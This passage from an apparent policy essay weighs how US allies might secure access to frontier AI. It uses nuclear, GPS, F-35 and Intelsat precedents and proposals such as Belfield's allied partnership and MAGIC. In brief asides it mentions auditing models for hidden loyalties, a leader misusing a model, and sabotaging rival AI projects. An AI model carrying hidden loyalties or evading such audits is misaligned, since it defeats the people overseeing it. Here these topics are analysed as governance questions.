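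Britain's nuclear capability alone does not explain the timing of the agreement. The agreement came six years after Britain's first test, and Eisenhower made his promise before Britain had a working hydrogen bomb. Sputnik gave the United States a reason to want help, and Macmillan was on good terms with Eisenhower. France tested a bomb in 1960 and never received a comparable agreement. Having its own weapon helped an ally bargain, but the ally also needed an American government that wanted a partner.

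The 1958 agreement has lasted far longer than the secret promises. In 1959 the two governments amended it so that Britain could buy weapon components other than warheads and nuclear materials could move in both directions, according to Hansard. The provisions on transferring materials and equipment had an end date, which successive governments kept extending. President Carter moved it to the end of 1984, and the White House (2014) sent Congress a ten-year extension to the end of 2024. An amendment signed in July 2024 removed the end date, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). It took effect on 14 November 2024, according to Pollard (2025) in *USA*, a ministerial answer to Parliament.

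Parliament and Congress both had a chance to object. Seven British MPs asked for a debate because they thought the extension broke the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*. Parliament's scrutiny was limited because the amendment would pass automatically unless either house voted against it, and some of its contents were secret. But legislators knew the agreement existed, so they could not undo it by accident.

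Even this agreement does not oblige the United States to give Britain whatever it asks for. Under the 1958 law, the president must find that each proposed transfer will promote American security without unreasonable risk. The partnership lasts partly because both countries have built their weapons programmes around it, and leaving would be very expensive for Britain.

### Fuchs and the cost of sharing

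Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who became a British citizen, went to the United States with the British mission under the Quebec Agreement. British officials certified that he could be trusted, and the Americans accepted their word without further inquiry, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951). He worked on the separation of uranium in New York and then on the bomb at Los Alamos, and passed the secrets of both to the Soviet Union. Police arrested him in February 1950.

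The committee estimated that Fuchs and three other people with access to atomic secrets had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Papers Past's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* reported that the chairman of the American atomic energy commission thought Fuchs had advanced it by one to two years. Both estimates were informed guesses, since neither the committee nor the chairman had inside knowledge of the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so an 18-month delay would have moved the test to early 1951 and extended the American monopoly from about four years to five and a half.

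Sharing with Britain caused only part of that loss. Three of the four people (Fuchs, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo) came through the British side of the project, although the committee had no proof that Pontecorvo spied before he fled to the Soviet Union. The fourth, David Greenglass, was an American soldier at Los Alamos. Decades later the public learned that Theodore Hall, an American physicist there, had also given the Soviets information about the bomb, so a purely American project would have leaked too, though probably less.

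The best evidence in favour of the cut-off is that the committee knew of no successful atomic spying inside the United States after mid-1946, while the British programme had lost Fuchs and Pontecorvo. Ending the exchange limited what spies in the British programme could learn about later American weapons, but it could not protect the secrets Fuchs had already given away.

His arrest also set back Britain's diplomacy. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, recalled that talks on wider cooperation went into a "deep freezer" for the rest of his time in office. *What's the Context?*, by British government historians, agrees that the talks stopped but finds that the fundamentals of atomic cooperation did not change. Both accounts can be right, because Arneson reported after the arrest that the limited exchange of 1948 was still running. Eight years after the Fuchs case, Congress allowed more sharing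 with Britain than ever, so it evidently thought the risk could be managed.

The Fuchs case is a warning for any group whose members accept one another's security clearances, as the Five Eyes do. The Americans did not check Fuchs independently, so Britain's mistake exposed them too. A joint vetting team, or a rule that each recipient sees only what it needs, would have reduced the damage. Fuchs had complete access to both the uranium work in New York and the weapons work at Los Alamos, though few members of the project needed both.

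### A worse signal for civilians

A GPS receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites. It finds each distance by multiplying the signal's travel time by the speed of light, so a timing error of 100 nanoseconds makes the distance wrong by about 30 metres. From 1990 the American military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate by adding small errors to the satellites' timing. Under this policy, called Selective Availability, a civilian receiver's position could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. Military receivers had keys to an encrypted signal that let them avoid the errors.

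The United States shared those keys with the armed forces of selected allies. Those forces could use a better service than the public could, but they depended on the United States to keep supplying new keys. The arrangement resembles OpenAI's tiered access to its cyber models.

The deliberate degradation of the civilian GPS signal became hard to defend. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, American forces had too few military receivers and used civilian ones, so the Pentagon switched the errors off for a time. The US Coast Guard broadcast corrections that removed most of the error near the coast, so one part of the government was paying to undo the work of another. President Bill Clinton ended the degradation on 1 May 2000, and in 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to produce it.

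Clinton gave another reason for the change: the military could now deny GPS signals in a particular region. Selective Availability had made GPS less accurate for American drivers and pilots too. Regional denial lets the United States cut off an enemy or an ally while its own citizens keep their service. Allies got a better everyday signal, but the US government could now withhold it from them more easily. Nationality checks by AI developers would give the government a similar power over access to their models.

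### Why Europe still paid for Galileo

The European Commission proposed Galileo in 1999, while the United States was still degrading the civilian GPS signal. EU governments approved its development in March 2002, almost two years after Clinton had ended that policy. By then the civilian signal was good and free, and European armies in NATO could use the encrypted one. The governments went ahead because the United States could still deny the signal and owed European users no guarantee of service. They also wanted the contracts and skills for European industry.

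The American government at first opposed Galileo. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, warned European defence ministers that its planned signals could interfere with those of the American military. After the EU committed to building the system, the two sides negotiated an agreement, signed in 2004, that made the civilian signals compatible and separated Europe's encrypted signal from the new American military one. Europe had used GPS without any say over it, but once it had a credible plan for its own satellites, it became a party to a treaty about both systems, much as Britain had become a treaty partner after building its bomb.

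Independence took a long time and cost a lot. A plan to share the expense with private investors collapsed in 2007, and Galileo did not offer its first services until December 2016. For Galileo and a smaller system that improves GPS signals over Europe, the EU budgeted about €3.4 billion for 2007–2013, €7 billion for 2014–2020 and €9 billion for 2021–2027. The total is about €19.4 billion over 21 years, or roughly €2 a year for each of the EU's 450 million people.

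Purely as insurance, spending about €0.9 billion a year is worthwhile if the yearly chance of losing GPS, multiplied by the damage, is at least that large. A 1% chance of €90 billion in damage would be enough. The insurance was not necessarily a waste just because the United States never cut Europe off. Having both systems also protects against ordinary faults. When Galileo's services failed for about a week in July 2019, most receivers carried on with GPS.

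Britain then lost full access to Galileo, which it had helped to pay for, because that access depended on EU membership. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the Commission excluded British companies from security-sensitive work on the system and would not let Britain help run the encrypted signal. The British government spent more than £90 million studying a system of its own, which it expected to cost £3–5 billion, before dropping the plan in 2020.

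### Where AI is different

The nuclear and GPS cases both support the concern that allies will build their own version of a technology if the offer to share it can be withdrawn. Guaranteed access is harder to write into an agreement for frontier AI than it was for those technologies, and frontier AI is also harder for allies to duplicate.

| | Atomic weapons, 1943–1958 | GPS | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
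| Owner | American government | American government | Private companies |
| What an ally keeps after a cut-off | Its scientists' knowledge | Receivers that work with other systems | Nothing, if a host runs the model |
| Useful life | Decades | Decades | Months to a few years |
| Cost of serving one more user | Staff time and materials | Almost nothing | Scarce computing power |

Under the 1946 act, the American government owned all bomb material and every plant that could make it in quantity, so in its 1958 agreement with Britain it was promising its own property. A government that promises access to a privately owned AI model needs a contract or a law to make the developer supply it, and the developer may go bankrupt or replace the model. Private ownership can also help allies. Anthropic had reason to oppose the June directive because it lost foreign customers under it, while Britain had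 no American company lobbying on its behalf in 1946.

AI models also go out of date much faster than nuclear weapons. A bomb design from 1952 would still work, so Britain could build its weapon slowly without it becoming obsolete. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of between 2 and 3.5 each year. Britain took about 5.75 years to get from its decision to its first test. If costs kept growing at those rates for that long, reaching the frontier would cost between about 54 (2^5.75) and 1,340 (3.5^5.75) times as much. Growth that fast may well stop before then, but an ally that budgeted for today's frontier could still finish years late with a model too outdated to be useful.

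This makes it much harder for allies to win better terms the way Britain did. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier models. If Congress offered AI access only to countries that had made "substantial progress" on their own, hardly any American allies would qualify, and those that did would need the help least. Most allies would have to bargain with something else, as Britain did with uranium. The 1947 negotiations are a discouraging example, because the United States linked the ore to aid that Britain needed more.

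Because AI models become obsolete quickly, the harm from a theft is different too. The Soviet Union could use Fuchs's information for decades, whereas a stolen model soon falls behind newer ones. But Soviet scientists had to build reactors and factories before they could test a bomb. They tested one four years after Fuchs began sending them material from Los Alamos. Someone who stole a model's weights and had enough chips could run it the same day, so defenders would have far less time to respond, even if the danger passed sooner.

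An ally that uses a hosted model can also lose it far more suddenly than Britain lost its nuclear partnership. The quarrel over atomic information lasted months, and British scientists kept what they had learned in America. GPS is a closer comparison, since the United States could deny the signal quickly. But a modern receiver can switch to Galileo without its owner noticing, while organisations that had built Fable 5 into their work could not switch to another model so easily. They would also need to find computing power to run the replacement when every other user that had been cut off was looking for it too.

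## A proposed allied partnership on the model of the F-35

An ally that cannot afford its own frontier developer could buy a share in a joint one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in partnership with the leading companies. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, compares the project to the Joint Strike Fighter programme, through which the United States and eight allies developed the F-35. The member governments would help pay for and run the project, so its founding agreement could give them operational access from the start, whereas governments in the cases so far wanted access to models that companies had already built.

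People often call such ideas a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield prefers the F-35 comparison because frontier AI has obvious military uses, and he thinks admitting rivals such as China, as some scientific collaborations have, would invite theft.

### Members, money and security

The members would be the United States, Canada, Australia, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and European allies such as the Netherlands and France. Belfield's list of possible companies includes OpenAI, Anthropic and the largest American technology firms, as well as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which makes them in Taiwan, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

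Belfield's case for pooling starts with the cost of training. OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-2, and he thinks another jump of that size is possible by 2030. That jump would take tens of millions of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. He accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms made training cheaper or if developers could spread the work across many distant computers.

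| Party | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| United States | Land, permits, power and security |
| Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Chips and the equipment to make them |
| Britain and Canada | AI researchers and a long record of sharing intelligence |
| Canada, France, Scandinavia | Cheap electricity |
| Companies | Staff, expertise and investment |

All the member states would also contribute money. Because Belfield wants the training computers in the United States, Canadian or French electricity would mainly help members run finished models at home.

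The partnership would begin with a pilot. Members would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips, because other customers would already have ordered the current one. If the pilot worked, they would pay for a larger cluster every one to two years. Later, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield's proposal would not ban private companies from training frontier models, but chip makers would give the partnership priority for their best chips and might eventually sell them only to the partnership.

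The partnership could host the finished model and answer members' requests, or it could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. The United States would have first access and gain the most.

American security agencies would protect the site and vet its staff. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the protection of model weights from level 1 to level 5. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level 3, which would probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. He wrote that keeping out a determined state takes level 4 or 5. Staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, disclose their finances and ask permission to travel abroad. He expects these restrictions to slow research and put off recruits. He also warns that secrecy stops people from questioning bad assumptions,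 as when Americans wrongly feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. If the weights were sent abroad, every licensed recipient would have to protect them to the same standard, so hosted access fits this security plan much better.

Belfield designed the partnership to work alongside three other institutions. Domestic rules would require companies to report and test large training runs, an international agency would set common standards, and a Secure Chips Agreement would stop exports of the best chips to countries that failed to meet those standards. Countries might have to join the chips agreement before they could join the partnership. The agency could inspect the partnership and its licensed recipients.

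### Why Washington might refuse

The American government may not want allies to have a say in how it uses such a powerful technology. If members had to reach consensus, they could deadlock, and if they voted, the allies could outvote Washington. Belfield would therefore leave the main decisions to the United States. It would inform and consult its allies, who could object or leave but would have no formal vote. He admits that even this would not satisfy a government that wanted to share nothing, and that such a government would have to pay for a more expensive project of its own.

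Washington may also fear spies, and Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, the British physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield replies that the United States already shares secret intelligence and weapons technology with close allies, which have convinced it that their security is adequate. He would also keep the computers on American soil.

He thinks the United States has good reasons to want allies. They would share the cost, and spreading the debt over several governments might make it cheaper to finance. They also have chips and researchers that the project needs. The partnership would have to explain its plans to them, which would make it harder for one leader to make a reckless decision in secret.

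If Washington refused, the allies could threaten to build a competing model. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years. Belfield regards a competing model as a distant second-best for the allies, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence.

Leaving the decisions to the United States makes the proposal easier for Washington to accept but makes the allies a much weaker check on an American president. Britain's wartime veto over the bomb was a stronger formal right than any Belfield's partnership would give its members, although he says allies had no part in the Manhattan Project's decisions. The members' main power would be to leave. The Netherlands and Taiwan could do real damage by withholding the next generation of chips or chip-making machines. But the partnership would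 keep the chips it already had, so this would hardly affect a president who planned to misuse a model within weeks. Denmark would do the partnership very little harm by leaving, and would lose its own access.

### What F-35 partners paid for

The eight original partners joined the F-35 programme at three levels. According to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024), countries that paid more had more influence over the aircraft's design and more access to the technology its development produced. Britain's level also let it place staff throughout the programme office, including a national deputy at director level.

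| Level | Partners | Payment towards development | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Britain | $2 billion | 8% |
| II | Italy; the Netherlands | $1 billion; $800 million | 4%; 3% |
| III | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway, Turkey | $125–175 million each | 0.5–0.7% each |

If Britain's $2 billion was about 8% of the estimated development cost, the total was about $25 billion, and the other partners' shares can be calculated from that. Belfield puts the initial research and development at $400 billion, which is far too high. The Pentagon's estimate of $485.2 billion covers both development and the production of 2,470 aircraft. Belfield uses his figure to suggest that allies have already shared a project as expensive as a frontier AI cluster. The F-35 partners together paid about 18% of the development cost, or roughly $4.5 billion. The same share of a $400 billion cluster would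 be $72 billion, about 16 times as much.

The levels applied only to the development phase and did not set the order of access, though Belfield suggests they did. All the partners signed the same agreement for production. Under it, they share costs according to how many aircraft each plans to buy, and the programme office sets the delivery schedule. The programme's pace is also a poor model for AI, since the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, 23 years after development began.

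### Control of the software, and Turkey's removal

An ally that owns F-35s still depends on the United States. The aircraft uses mission data files to tell friendly, hostile and unknown signals apart. According to Defense-Aerospace's *US Software Stranglehold Threatens F-35 Foreign Operations*, partners help pay for the laboratories that update these files, but the laboratories are all in the United States, half their staff are American and the source code stays under American control. Some countries have tried to protect their secrets within this system. TWZ's *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* reports that the Netherlands walled off parts of its reprogramming work, though the work still takes place in the United States.

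According to TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, there is no evidence that the United States can disable the jets remotely, but they would gradually lose much of their value without American support. An ally that held a model's weights would be in a similar position, while one with hosted access would be worse off.

Turkey lost its place in the programme in 2019. It had committed $175 million, planned to buy 100 aircraft and had companies making more than 900 components, according to Bianet's *Turkey may finally get F-35s a decade after it turned to Russia*. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, formally handed over Turkey's first jet in June 2018, but the jet stayed in the United States for pilot training. On 12 July 2019 Turkey received the first parts of a Russian S-400 air defence system. Five days later the White House announced Turkey's removal, saying the F-35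 "cannot coexist with a Russian intelligence collection platform", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump kicks Turkey out of F-35 program in historic NATO rupture* (2019). Six aircraft built for Turkey are still in storage in the United States.

The American worry was reasonable, because a radar system operating near the jets could help Russia learn to detect them. But Turkey had no neutral body to hear its case. Its foreign ministry called the removal unilateral and complained that its proposal for a working group involving NATO had gone unanswered. The Pentagon said the other partners were "aligned" with the decision, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Removing NATO Ally Turkey From Stealth Fighter Jet Program* (2019).

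Turkey's industrial contribution did not keep it in the F-35 programme, even though its removal hurt the other members. An American government watchdog later warned that the removal would probably worsen parts shortages, Daily Sabah reported. This suggests that allies' contributions to an AI partnership may not protect their access, although Turkish parts were easier to replace than TSMC's chips.

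Turkey's removal was also much quicker than its reinstatement. In December 2019 Congress barred F-35 transfers to Turkey until the administration certifies, among other things, that Turkey no longer has the S-400 and will not reacquire it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)* (2026). On 1 December 2026 Trump said that Turkey had agreed to give up the S-400 and would get F-35s, according to ABC News' *Trump says Turkey has agreed to remove Russian defense systems* (2026). American officials still have to verify the transfer.

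Members of an AI partnership could have a similar quarrel over Chinese models. Washington might object if an ally ran a Chinese open-weight model as a fallback on the same computers as the partnership's model. The founding agreement could prevent many such disputes by listing which foreign systems members may use and how strictly they must separate them from the partnership's model. It could also let other members examine the evidence before the United States suspends a member.

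### Selling access in tiers

An AI partnership could offer its larger contributors earlier access, more computing power, fewer safeguards and a stronger right to audit the project. The invented scheme below follows the F-35 levels closely.

| Term | United States | Large contributor | Small contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a new model | None | One month | Three months |
| Share of members' computing power | 82% | 8% | 0.6% |
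| Safeguards | Off when needed | Off for vetted cyber teams | Same as for the public |
| Right to audit | Complete | Staff inside the project | Written summaries |

How much a wait matters depends on how often new models appear. Belfield expects a new generation every 12 to 24 months, so a small contributor that waits three months for each one would lack the newest model for an eighth to a quarter of the time. But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only 84 days after Mythos 5. At that pace, a member with a three-month wait would never have the newest version. ENISA was in this position with Mythos 5 in September.

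Suppose the members' governments share a million chips under these quotas, and each copy of the model needs 64, the minimum that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. The large contributor could run 1,250 copies and the small one about 90. Ninety copies could do a lot of useful work on a small country's cyber defence, but the United States could run about 12,800 and use many of them for research. The quotas would also need protection in a crisis, when the American government would most want its allies' chips.

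Money is a poor basis for deciding who can switch off safeguards. Danish and British staff who defend hospitals against cyberattacks have the same need for a model that will analyse attack code, and could do the same harm with it. The decision should depend on the task and on how well the country has vetted its staff, as in OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders.

Selling the right to audit would be even worse. Auditors would inspect the records of who used the model and for what, and examine the model itself for hidden loyalties. A country that paid 0.6% is as independent of the American president as one that paid 8%, so its auditors are just as useful as a check. Forethought wanted trusted recipients to have the same access as the head of state, which such a scheme would deliberately deny them. A better version would sell computing power in proportion to contributions and give every member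 the same right to audit.

### An earlier coalition, and the danger of one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a better-known case for an allied project a few months before Belfield. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, he predicted that the American government would lead a national AI project by 2027 or 2028. He wanted a close coalition of democracies, modeled on the wartime Quebec Agreement, to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain. A wider group of countries would share the peaceful benefits if they accepted restrictions on their own AI development.

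Aschenbrenner mainly wanted the coalition to stay ahead of China, and he expected the project to end up under national security control. Belfield also wanted a lead, but he gave companies a larger role and spent more time on how to reassure rivals. By late 2026 neither coalition existed, and private companies were still competing to build the best models.

Belfield's plan to absorb those companies would reduce frontier AI "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He concedes that this could stifle new ideas and that Congress and the courts would have to watch the partnership closely, but he thinks rising costs are already concentrating frontier AI among very few developers. That concentration was still limited in September 2026, when five American developers signed the White House accord.

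*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) considers whether to merge Western development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A single project would give thieves fewer targets, and its developers would no longer have to race other Western companies. But it would probably be more bureaucratic and would put great power in one organisation. Hadshar and Davidson are very uncertain about the overall balance, but Forethought summarises their tentative view as being that merging would be bad because it would concentrate power.

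Allied members could make a merged project safer than a purely American one, but only if they could stop its misuse. They mostly couldn't, because the computers would be in the United States and Americans would make the decisions. A president who wanted sole control would have to take over only the merged project, whereas today he would have to deal with several companies, some of which might resist. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a company can resist, though not without harm to itself.

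Licensing models to several companies would reduce the concentration a little. If the partnership only trained the models and left those companies to adapt and sell them, it could not charge the public monopoly prices. However, its staff would still have each model first, so it would have the same insider problem that private developers have now. The partnership could avoid this danger by never absorbing its competitors. Allies would then have a share in one frontier project, and private companies could still challenge it. The members would have to give up some of the security benefits of a merger and find the money to keep up with those companies.

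### Inside and outside the alliance

The partnership would narrow the gap between the United States and its allies, but it could widen the gap between all of them and everyone else. The earlier assumption that the length of task a model can complete doubles every four months gives a rough estimate of both effects. Suppose that allies now wait three months after the American government for a new model and other countries wait six. The American model can then complete tasks 1.7 times as long as the allies' model can, and 2.8 times as long as the other countries' model can. If the partnership cut the allies' wait to one month but raised the other countries' wait to twelve, the ratio would fall to 1.2 for allies and rise to 8 for other countries.

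Countries outside the partnership would turn to Chinese companies if those companies offered something better before the twelve months were up. But the Secure Chips Agreement would make it harder for these countries to run or build a strong model of their own. Belfield expects complaints from large chip buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and compares them to complaints that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty unfairly allows some countries to have nuclear weapons but not others. He replies that countries could earn access to chips by meeting the agreed standards. This is better than a permanent ban, but a country that qualified would still not be a member of the partnership or have early access to its models.

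In the extreme case, the partnership could end up ruling the people outside it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether AI might improve so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. A group of democracies would be a better candidate for that role than one company or one president, but most of the world's people would have no vote in any of its member states.

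### Sabotage, racing and time for safety

A rival that expected to lose this much might try to stop the partnership before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that when a state comes close to building superintelligence, its rivals have reason to fear that it will either use the system to dominate them or lose control of it. This gives them a strong motive to stop the project first, by hacking its training runs, damaging its power supply or, at the extreme, bombing its data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and argues that the threat of sabotage could deter any state from trying to win alone.

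Belfield's partnership would be an obvious target for attack. A five-gigawatt site is impossible to hide, and if the partnership had absorbed its competitors, an attack on a few buildings could stop most frontier AI training in the West. The partnership's chips would come largely from Taiwan, which China claims and could blockade.

Belfield thinks a rival that cannot win the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or try to force the project to stop through measures ranging from sanctions and cyberattacks to military strikes. In his view, allies make the last choice less likely, because an American president would struggle to persuade several governments to join a surprise attack without anyone finding out. The partnership could also show rivals edited versions of its risk assessments and let them monitor its computers without seeing the content of the work.

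He also argues that a clear lead would give the partnership time for safety. If it were twelve months ahead, it could stop for six to test a model and still be six months ahead. A company only weeks ahead of its competitors could not pause that long without losing its lead. But this calculation assumes that China keeps working at the same speed. If the partnership frightened China into working one and a half times as fast, a six-month pause would cut the lead to three months, and an eight-month pause would eliminate it. A wider American lead could persuade China that racing is pointless or make it try harder, and Hadshar and Davidson are unsure which effect would be stronger.

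Even a secure lead helps safety only if the people in charge use it for testing. Under Belfield's rules, allies could ask for a pause, but the American government would decide. A large lead would also give China more reason to attack while it still could, so the partnership would need to provide convincing evidence that it wasn't preparing its own attack. China would have more reason to believe American assurances if allied staff could see every training run and report any that broke the rules.

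## An international body as recipient

Belfield's allied partnership would exclude most countries. An international body could include them, but proposals for one tend to conflate three different jobs: inspecting what developers do, owning or building the models, and receiving access to models that others have built. Guaranteed early access requires a body that can do the third job, but writers on AI governance have given far more thought to the first two.

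### Inspectors

The usual model for an inspecting body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras to check that countries do not turn civilian material into weapons. Belfield proposes a similar agency for AI. It would develop from the national AI institutes and international AI summits, then monitor whether countries apply agreed safeguards, and later test audits of data centres. He thinks the nuclear comparison works well because so few firms make AI hardware. Each nuclear-related product under the main export-control arrangement has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

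Inspectors can measure uranium by weighing it, but they have to run an AI model to find out what it can do. An AI agency would therefore need access to evaluate models, often before release, and its staff would learn about some of the attacks a model can carry out. Belfield also proposes that the agency promote research, access and the sharing of benefits, much as the IAEA promotes civilian nuclear power. A duty to promote access is much weaker than a duty to supply it, so members couldn't rely on that duty to get a particular model.

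The IAEA runs one scheme that resembles guaranteed access. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to refuel one large reactor, for members that lose their supply and cannot buy fuel elsewhere. An AI equivalent would hold a copy of a recent model for countries in the position America's allies were in during June 2026. Because models become outdated quickly, the body running the reserve would also need a right to new ones.

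### Owners and builders

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a far bolder nuclear plan to the United Nations. An Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous atomic activity in the world, from uranium mines to processing plants. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but governments never put it into effect.

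Whatever its other motives, the Soviet government reasonably objected that the Baruch Plan would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Any plan that asks other countries to stop developing AI while the leader keeps its own models for a time will meet the same objection.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an AI authority similar to Baruch's. A treaty would make MAGIC the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would order cloud-computing companies to block any other training run above a set size. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used 20 times that many to train GPT-4, so the limit would have ruled out new models of that size in 2023.

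MAGIC's staff would work in separate compartments on networks cut off from the internet. They would undergo background checks and continuing checks on their private lives, could go to prison for disclosing secrets, and could not do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

*Taking control* (2023) argues that MAGIC, the proposed international consortium, would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. Yet most members would not use MAGIC's models. They would share in its results, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries, after staff had checked that these were safe. Hausenloy and colleagues also want MAGIC to vet its research before showing it to scientists from member countries. MAGIC's own staff would therefore have the early access, and under the proposed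 ban no other developer would have a comparable model. Their paper does not address whether governments would agree to the ban.

### Receivers

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to describing a body that receives models. Its proposed Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies, would distribute advanced AI to societies that lack the means to obtain it, and might also develop some models. The paper compares the Collaborative to the vaccine alliance Gavi and to the IAEA's fuel reserve. A separate AI Safety Project would give researchers computing power and access to advanced models for safety work. This is closer to evaluation access than to the operational access the Collaborative would offer.

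Ho and colleagues warn that the Safety Project could struggle to get the models it needs, and that the Collaborative might be unable to widely distribute models that have military uses. A legal right to early access would help the Safety Project but would make it riskier for the Collaborative to distribute models, because nobody would yet know much about the newest models' dangers.

| Proposal | Main job | What ordinary members would get |
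|---|---|---|
| Belfield's AI agency | Inspecting | Assurance about developers, some help with access |
| Baruch Plan | Owning | Civilian atomic energy under the authority's control |
| MAGIC | Building, as a monopoly | Results, after safety checks |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Distributing, perhaps building | Use of suitable models |
| AI Safety Project | Receiving, for research | Safety research |

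Forethought's work on coups also names international organisations among the trusted recipients, but only in passing. Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for a body that would receive every new frontier model before its release.

### Who could outvote whom in Intelsat

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a promising and neglected model for an international AI project, though they don't claim it is clearly better than CERN or the Manhattan Project. Intelsat began in 1964 as a joint venture to own and run the world's communications satellites. It owned its technology rather than receiving access to someone else's, but it is a rare case in which the United States led in a strategic technology and agreed to share control of it.

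The members funded the system and in return got satellite links, a share of the earnings and free use of the technical information from the work. COMSAT, an American company that Congress had set up for the purpose, managed the system. Each member's votes equalled its share of the costs. The table gives the original shares from the treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

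| Member | Votes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Twelve other European states | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone. But a meeting required the presence of other members with at least 8.5 votes between them. Britain had 8.4, so it and the United States could not hold a meeting without a third member.

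Decisions on 14 listed subjects, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts and launches, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. The United States had 61, so a decision needed at least 73.5. The other members had 39 in total, so they could pass nothing without the Americans, but they could block a decision by withholding more than 26.5 votes (39 − 12.5). The Europeans together had 30.5, enough to block a decision.

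For some of these subjects, the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 votes if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Blocking a decision then took more than 39 − 8.5 = 30.5 votes, and the Europeans had exactly 30.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so if all three sided with the United States, a united Europe could delay a decision for 60 days but not block it.

The treaty limited later members to 17% of the votes in total, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion. The American share could therefore never fall below 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6%. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, but that would have shrunk to 49.9% and cost the United States its guaranteed majority.)

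Enlargement also weakened Europe. If newcomers held a fraction *n* of the votes, the Europeans had 30.5 × (1 − *n*) and needed more than 26.5 + 61*n* to block a listed decision, so they lost that power once *n* passed about 4.4%. When newcomers held the full 17%, the United States could get its 12.5 extra votes from them alone. Admitting more states to an AI body could likewise strengthen the leading country, if the rules let it choose which partners to win over.

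According to Forethought, members took most decisions unanimously. Votes still mattered, since each side knew what would happen if the talks failed.

### The American share after 1973

The United States got these terms by promising to negotiate new ones later. Talks began in 1969, and the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) took effect in February 1973. It capped any one governor's share of the votes on Intelsat's board at 40%, however much that governor's country used the satellites, and split the excess equally among the other governors. COMSAT gave up its management role by 1979.

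A substantive decision now needed the approval of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. An American governor with 40% needed at least three colleagues holding another 26.7% to pass anything by the first route. He could block that route alone, because everyone else together had only 60%. But on a board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule him by the second route, so he needed three allies to be sure of stopping a decision. Above the board was an assembly in which each state had one vote and substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority.

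In nine years, the American government went from passing ordinary decisions alone to having no guarantee that it could pass or block them. It knew when it signed in 1964 that its influence would decline, and accepted this to get the system running quickly on its own terms.

### What the United States gained from sharing

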